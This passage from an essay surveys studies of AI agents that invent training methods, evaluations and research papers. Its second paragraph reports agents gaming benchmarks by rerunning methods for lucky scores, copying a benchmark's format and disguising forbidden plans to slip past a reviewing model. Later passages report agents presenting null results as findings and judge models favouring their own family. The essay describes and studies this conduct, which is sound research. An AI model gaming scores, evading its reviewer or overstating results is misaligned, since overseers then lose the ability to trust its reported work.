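The improvements weren't only luck, though, because the agents' leading methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten problems. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents, so current models may not need an expert's guidance to find a training method once the benchmarks exist.

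Cheating was fairly rare. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed them. In 26 cases, an agent ran the same method again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the model that reviewed it.

A weakness in the scoring had a larger effect than the cheating. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions. But the instruction-following test had only 200 questions, so it couldn't reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods lowered the score on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand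 tries. The models had probably become worse at following instructions, even though the agents had followed the rules.

The same result shows why skill at improving a score isn't skill at designing an evaluation. An agent can tell from the score whether a new training method worked, but someone designing a test of honesty has no similar score to show whether the test measures honesty. They have to consider how a model could score well without being honest, and how an honest model could score badly. Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems and the benchmarks themselves, and inspected about 25 questions and 25 responses from each benchmark. They point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

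The agents' skill at finding shortcuts could still help with test design. A developer could give them a draft benchmark and reward them for raising the score without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. Each shortcut would be easy to confirm. This would catch tests that are easy to game, but it would miss a test that measures the wrong thing and can't be gamed.

### What happens without a score

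Working on research questions that have no fixed score is closer to inventing an evaluation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results. This method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, is itself new, and people invented it because automatic scoring excludes open-ended work and ordinary peer review is unreliable.

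Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the reviewers gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early, and each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both rejected ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments, then presented the lack of a result as a finding.

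One of the papers was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, so the agent had to decide what to measure. The reviewer objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its main traits and that one of its measures was weak and possibly circular. The agent's own model reviewer had raised similar doubts, including about how a fixed list of words could measure wordiness rather than topic. The model reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, without changing the approach.

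The evidence that models can recognise a bad measure before they can invent a good one is weak. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Two papers are also a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software had nearly all the same problems, so the failures weren't specific to one model, though neither model is now the strongest available.

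### Cheap trials and shared blind spots

The best argument for automating invention is that models can try many more bad ideas than people can with the same time and money. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding training hardware, and paid their human researchers $150. Petri can turn a rough idea into transcripts within minutes, so a researcher can drop a bad idea before spending a week on it. Wen and colleagues found that agents did much better when they developed ideas through quick experiments than when a model wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance.

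An imperfect filter can also save money. Suppose 5% of a model's ideas are useful, and a second model keeps 70% of the useful ideas and 30% of the rest. About 11% of the remaining ideas are then useful, which lowers the cost of a useful idea in the earlier example from $15,000 to about $6,900. However, the filter also discards 30% of the useful ideas before anyone has looked at them.

That loss matters more if the same kinds of idea disappear every time, and models do tend to converge on similar ideas. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique, which came from an earlier paper. Having a judge model reject anything insufficiently novel can partly reduce this repetition by pushing agents towards less familiar methods. But novelty alone doesn't make an idea good. On the final Petri audit, the resulting method did much better for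 power seeking and worse for flattery.

Blind spots shared by the inventing model and the model under test would be harder to fix. Suppose a model doesn't classify leaving out a failed test as dishonest. The same model would make such omissions when tested, but it wouldn't propose a test for them as the inventor or mark them down as the judge, so the evaluation would run normally and miss them.

There is little direct evidence of how common this is. Anthropic compared five models as Petri judges and found slight signs that some favoured models from their own family. GPT-5, for instance, rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. This is a bias in scoring, which is easier to detect than a failure to think of a test. Using models from several developers should help to the extent that their blind spots differ.

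People have blind spots too, and some researchers didn't foresee the shortcuts their agents took. But a developer who relies on models for the idea, the test and the scoring has fewer chances to notice a blind spot. Because no automatic measure of validity exists, generating more ideas won't reveal what is missing from all of them.

### The experiment that would settle it

A limited search found no study in which experts and models both proposed evaluations that someone then built and validated. The follow-up by Si and colleagues is the closest match, and a similar design would work here.

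Experts and models would receive the same brief, such as proposing a test for a tendency in coding agents that no current benchmark covers. The organisers would rewrite the proposals in a neutral style to hide their source, then assign them at random to engineers with a fixed budget. Other experts would search for earlier work to judge whether each proposal was new. A separate team would prepare model organisms to check each finished test. The organisers would later use records from real use to see whether the test had predicted anything that existing tests had missed.

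The main results would be the share of proposals that met all four conditions and the cost of each success. If 30% of the experts' proposals succeeded and 15% of the models' did, the study would need about 120 proposals from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each proposal took 103 hours to build, as in Si and colleagues' study, the total would be nearly 25,000 hours. At the rates they paid, that would cost around $640,000, excluding computing and validation.

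A cheaper start would be a shadow evaluation of evaluation design. Researchers who have built a new test but not yet published it would give a model the question that led to it. They would then have the model's version built, run both tests on the same models, and compare the results. It would also be worth including the best proposals that experts choose from a model's long list, since many developers would probably use such a system that way.
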